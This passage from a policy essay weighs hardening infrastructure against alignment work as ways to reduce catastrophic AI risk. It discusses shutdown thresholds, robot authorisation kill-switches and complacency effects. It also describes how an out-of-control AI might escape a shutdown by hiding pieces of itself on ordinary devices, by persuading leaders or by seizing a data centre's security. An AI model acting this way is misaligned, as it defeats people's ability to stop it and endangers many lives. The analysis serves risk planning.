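Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that we can predict a superintelligence would win even though nobody can say how, just as a beginner can predict that a chess program will win without foreseeing its moves. They doubt alignment research will succeed in time, so they want to prevent catastrophe through an international agreement not to build superintelligence. In the model's terms, they think *v* and *u* are both close to 100% and will stay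 there, so only *h* is worth reducing.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, blames this assumption for the lack of research on what to do once an AI is out of control. He argues that defenders don't need to outsmart a superintelligence if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. For example, robots could have hardware that shuts them down unless people regularly renew an encrypted authorisation. The AI would then have to use less certain methods, such as persuading people, and each uncertain step would make its plan more likely to fail or be discovered.

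He is right that several uncertain steps make a plan worse for the AI. But someone has to build these limits into the robots before the AI arrives. In *AI 2027*, the people in charge willingly gave the AI its authority, so they would presumably have renewed the authorisations too.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend both hardening and making AI less dangerous. Their paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), as Gandhi and colleagues summarise it, argues that changing what AI systems can do will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more people release powerful models without safeguards. Society should therefore also prepare for the harm, for instance with AI-enhanced cyber defence. On this view, safeguards give society time to harden its infrastructure. The argument is convincing for misuse, since open-weight models already trail the best ones by only months. It is less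 convincing for misalignment, because a good alignment method might also get cheaper and spread to every developer.

Saeri and colleagues give the best argument for concentrating on developers. One model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a single change to the model can reduce many dangers, whereas its users would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harms. Their experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility. But Saeri and colleagues don't expect voluntary action to be enough, because a developer who slows down to be careful bears all the losses while everyone shares the benefit.

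Much of this disagreement is about which row of the table holds most of the risk. Take mass death as the standard:

| Where the risk comes from | Cut in total risk from hardening |
|---|---|
| Half misuse, half moderately capable misaligned AI | 15% |
| A third from each of the three cases | 11% |
| 90% far superior AI, 5% from each of the others | 3% |

The first row is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although they might put even less weight on misalignment, and the last is closest to Yudkowsky and Soares'. Even if all four accepted the same invented numbers, their estimates of hardening's value would differ by a factor of five. Someone who puts resilience first can also count measures other than hardening, such as clean indoor air, which lowers *u*.

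### Cost, neglectedness and everyday benefits

Hardening everything would be very expensive. If better security cost each American water utility $200,000 a year, as in the earlier example, securing all 50,000 or so community systems would cost $10 billion a year. Securing only the largest 5,000, which supply most people, would cost $1 billion a year. At $500,000 a year each, the same money would pay for 2,000 alignment researchers, though it might be hard to find that many good ones. It is therefore more useful to compare alignment with the most valuable hardening, such as protecting an AI developer's model weights, translating a widely used program into a safer language or securing a controller that thousands of utilities share.

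Hendrycks' ratings roughly compare cyber defence with other research. He gave it two out of three for importance, and gave honest AI and power aversion three. He rated cyber defence lower because reckless groups might develop powerful AI themselves even if nobody could steal it. A higher rating for tractability made up the difference, because researchers could apply existing machine-learning methods without a fundamental breakthrough. His post also lists the objection that, although particular AI models may need better security, improving security in general isn't useful if even a world war is unlikely to end humanity.

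That objection is persuasive for someone who cares only about extinction, but much less so for someone who also cares about catastrophes that most people would survive. Hendrycks' full marks for neglectedness are out of date, because AI companies now run large programmes to find flaws. Extra money would probably do more good at a small utility that can't install its patches, or for a maintainer with a backlog of reports, than in the search for more flaws.

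Hardening also has benefits even if AI never threatens a catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Preventing a tenth of the lower figure would save $4.6 billion a year. Hardening may prevent less than that, because many of the experts expect deception to drive the increase, and even a perfectly secure computer won't stop a victim who is fooled by a faked video call from sending the money.

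These benefits make hardening easier to justify to a government that doubts the danger from AI. They are also a reason for people who fund AI safety to be selective. A bank already has good reason to pay for its own security, so a donor's money may only save the bank money. A donor achieves more where the target of an attack can't pay for security, or where most of the harm would fall on others, as it does on residents when a water utility is shut down.

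Some of the money for hardening couldn't go to making AI less dangerous. A water utility can't spend its customers' fees on alignment research, and few of its engineers could do that research. Mainly governments, foundations and AI companies can choose between the two, along with people who have skills that both kinds of work need.

### Making it safer to shut things down

The model so far leaves out an indirect effect that could matter more than blocking break-ins. To stop an AI that is out of control, leaders may have to cut off what it needs to operate, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. His plan ranges from isolating a single data centre, to shutting down networks or groups of data centres, to turning off power and production over a wide area as a last resort. That last step would disrupt food, water and medical care, possibly for billions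 of people.

Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill many people will hesitate to order one. Suppose the AI would kill *L* people if it succeeded, a shutdown would certainly stop it but would kill *K* people, and *p* is the chance that the AI really is about to succeed. A shutdown saves lives on average only if:

*p* > *K* ÷ *L*

If the AI would kill 100 million people and the shutdown would kill 20 million, leaders should act only if they are more than 20% sure of the threat. If stored food, local generators and hand-operated pumps cut the deaths from a shutdown to 2 million, they should act if they are more than 2% sure. The lower threshold matters a great deal early in a crisis, when the evidence is likely to be poor and the AI is easiest to stop.

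Unlike better software, a shutdown can also stop an AI that got its power through persuasion or because people gave it access. If leaders used shutdowns to stop half of all attempts that would otherwise succeed, both *v* and *u* would halve, and the risk in the first example would fall from 10% to 5%, as much as if *h* had halved. Gruetzemacher adds that the prospect of a shutdown people can withstand may deter some AIs from attacking.

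Most of the preparations are familiar. CISA already wants operators of critical infrastructure to have isolation plans, which would also help if a government cut the networks itself. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start. Denkenberger and other researchers have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but according to Gruetzemacher no country has used their findings to prepare.

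A shutdown might fail for several reasons. It works only while people still control the switches, so it wouldn't help against an AI that has taken over the power stations or won over the leaders. Even if people can carry out a shutdown, it may not eliminate the AI. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices and restarts when the power returns. People might then have to stay disconnected while they searched for it, and the death toll would rise every week. An AI running in many countries would also survive a shutdown in only one of them.

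Making shutdowns less harmful also makes false alarms more likely. A government that acts when it is only 2% sure will usually be wrong, and even the less deadly shutdown in the example kills 2 million people. Gruetzemacher would therefore generally let only milder measures be triggered automatically, and would require strong evidence and approval at the highest political level before turning off the power. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the speed that the preparations were meant to provide.

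### Complacency and systems that are hard to switch off

Hardening could also increase the risk by making people less careful with AI. In the first example, halving *v* lowers the risk from 10% to 7.5%. If developers and governments then relaxed and *h* rose from 20% to about 27%, the risk would return to 10%. Against a far superior AI, a rise in *h* from 20% to 20.3% would cancel the benefit. Complacency is therefore most dangerous if people see that hardening works against criminals and assume it will also work against a superintelligence.

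This could happen, for example, through developers' safety cases. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* notes that a developer might argue that its model makes society robust enough for the model to be safe on balance, even if some people misuse it. This argument could be correct, but a developer in a hurry has an incentive to overestimate how well hospitals and utilities are protected, and nobody has a good way to measure that protection.

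Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect on AI developers would be. Road safety offers a loose comparison. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit, but later research has mostly found that seat belts save many lives. However, drivers suffer much of the harm from their own recklessness, while most of the harm from an AI developer's recklessness can fall on other people.

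Hardening could also prevent the small disasters that persuade people to act. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected earlier disasters to lead to protective laws. If hardening stopped those disasters but not the final one, the laws might come too late. Even so, leaving a hospital unprotected for this reason would be a mistake, because it would certainly harm patients for a speculative political benefit. It would be better to make companies report failed attacks and near misses, since the break-ins of summer 2026 showed that an incident can serve as a warning without killing anyone.

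Hardening a system also makes it harder to switch off when people have a good reason to do so. A data centre with its own generators, locked control rooms and software that outsiders can't break into is well protected against thieves, but the same defences would protect an AI running there if it had taken over the centre's security. Cutting off the local grid wouldn't stop the AI until the generators ran out of fuel.

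Gruetzemacher proposes building a way to shut down such systems into their design from the start. Large power plants and grids would have a physical shutdown control that nobody could override by computer, and restarting them would take two people in person. If someone tampered with an emergency cut-off, the system would disconnect. But attackers could exploit these safeguards. Terrorists who reached a shutdown control could black out a region without any hacking, and if robots needed regular authorisation, an attacker who blocked the signal could stop them all at once.

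The conflict is smaller if governments set different requirements for different kinds of buildings. A hospital needs its own generator and enough fuel to last through a long shutdown. A large data centre that trains AI needs strong protection against theft, but people outside should be able to cut its power, including its backup supply. Its owners would probably object, because their customers, including some hospitals, pay for a service that never goes down.
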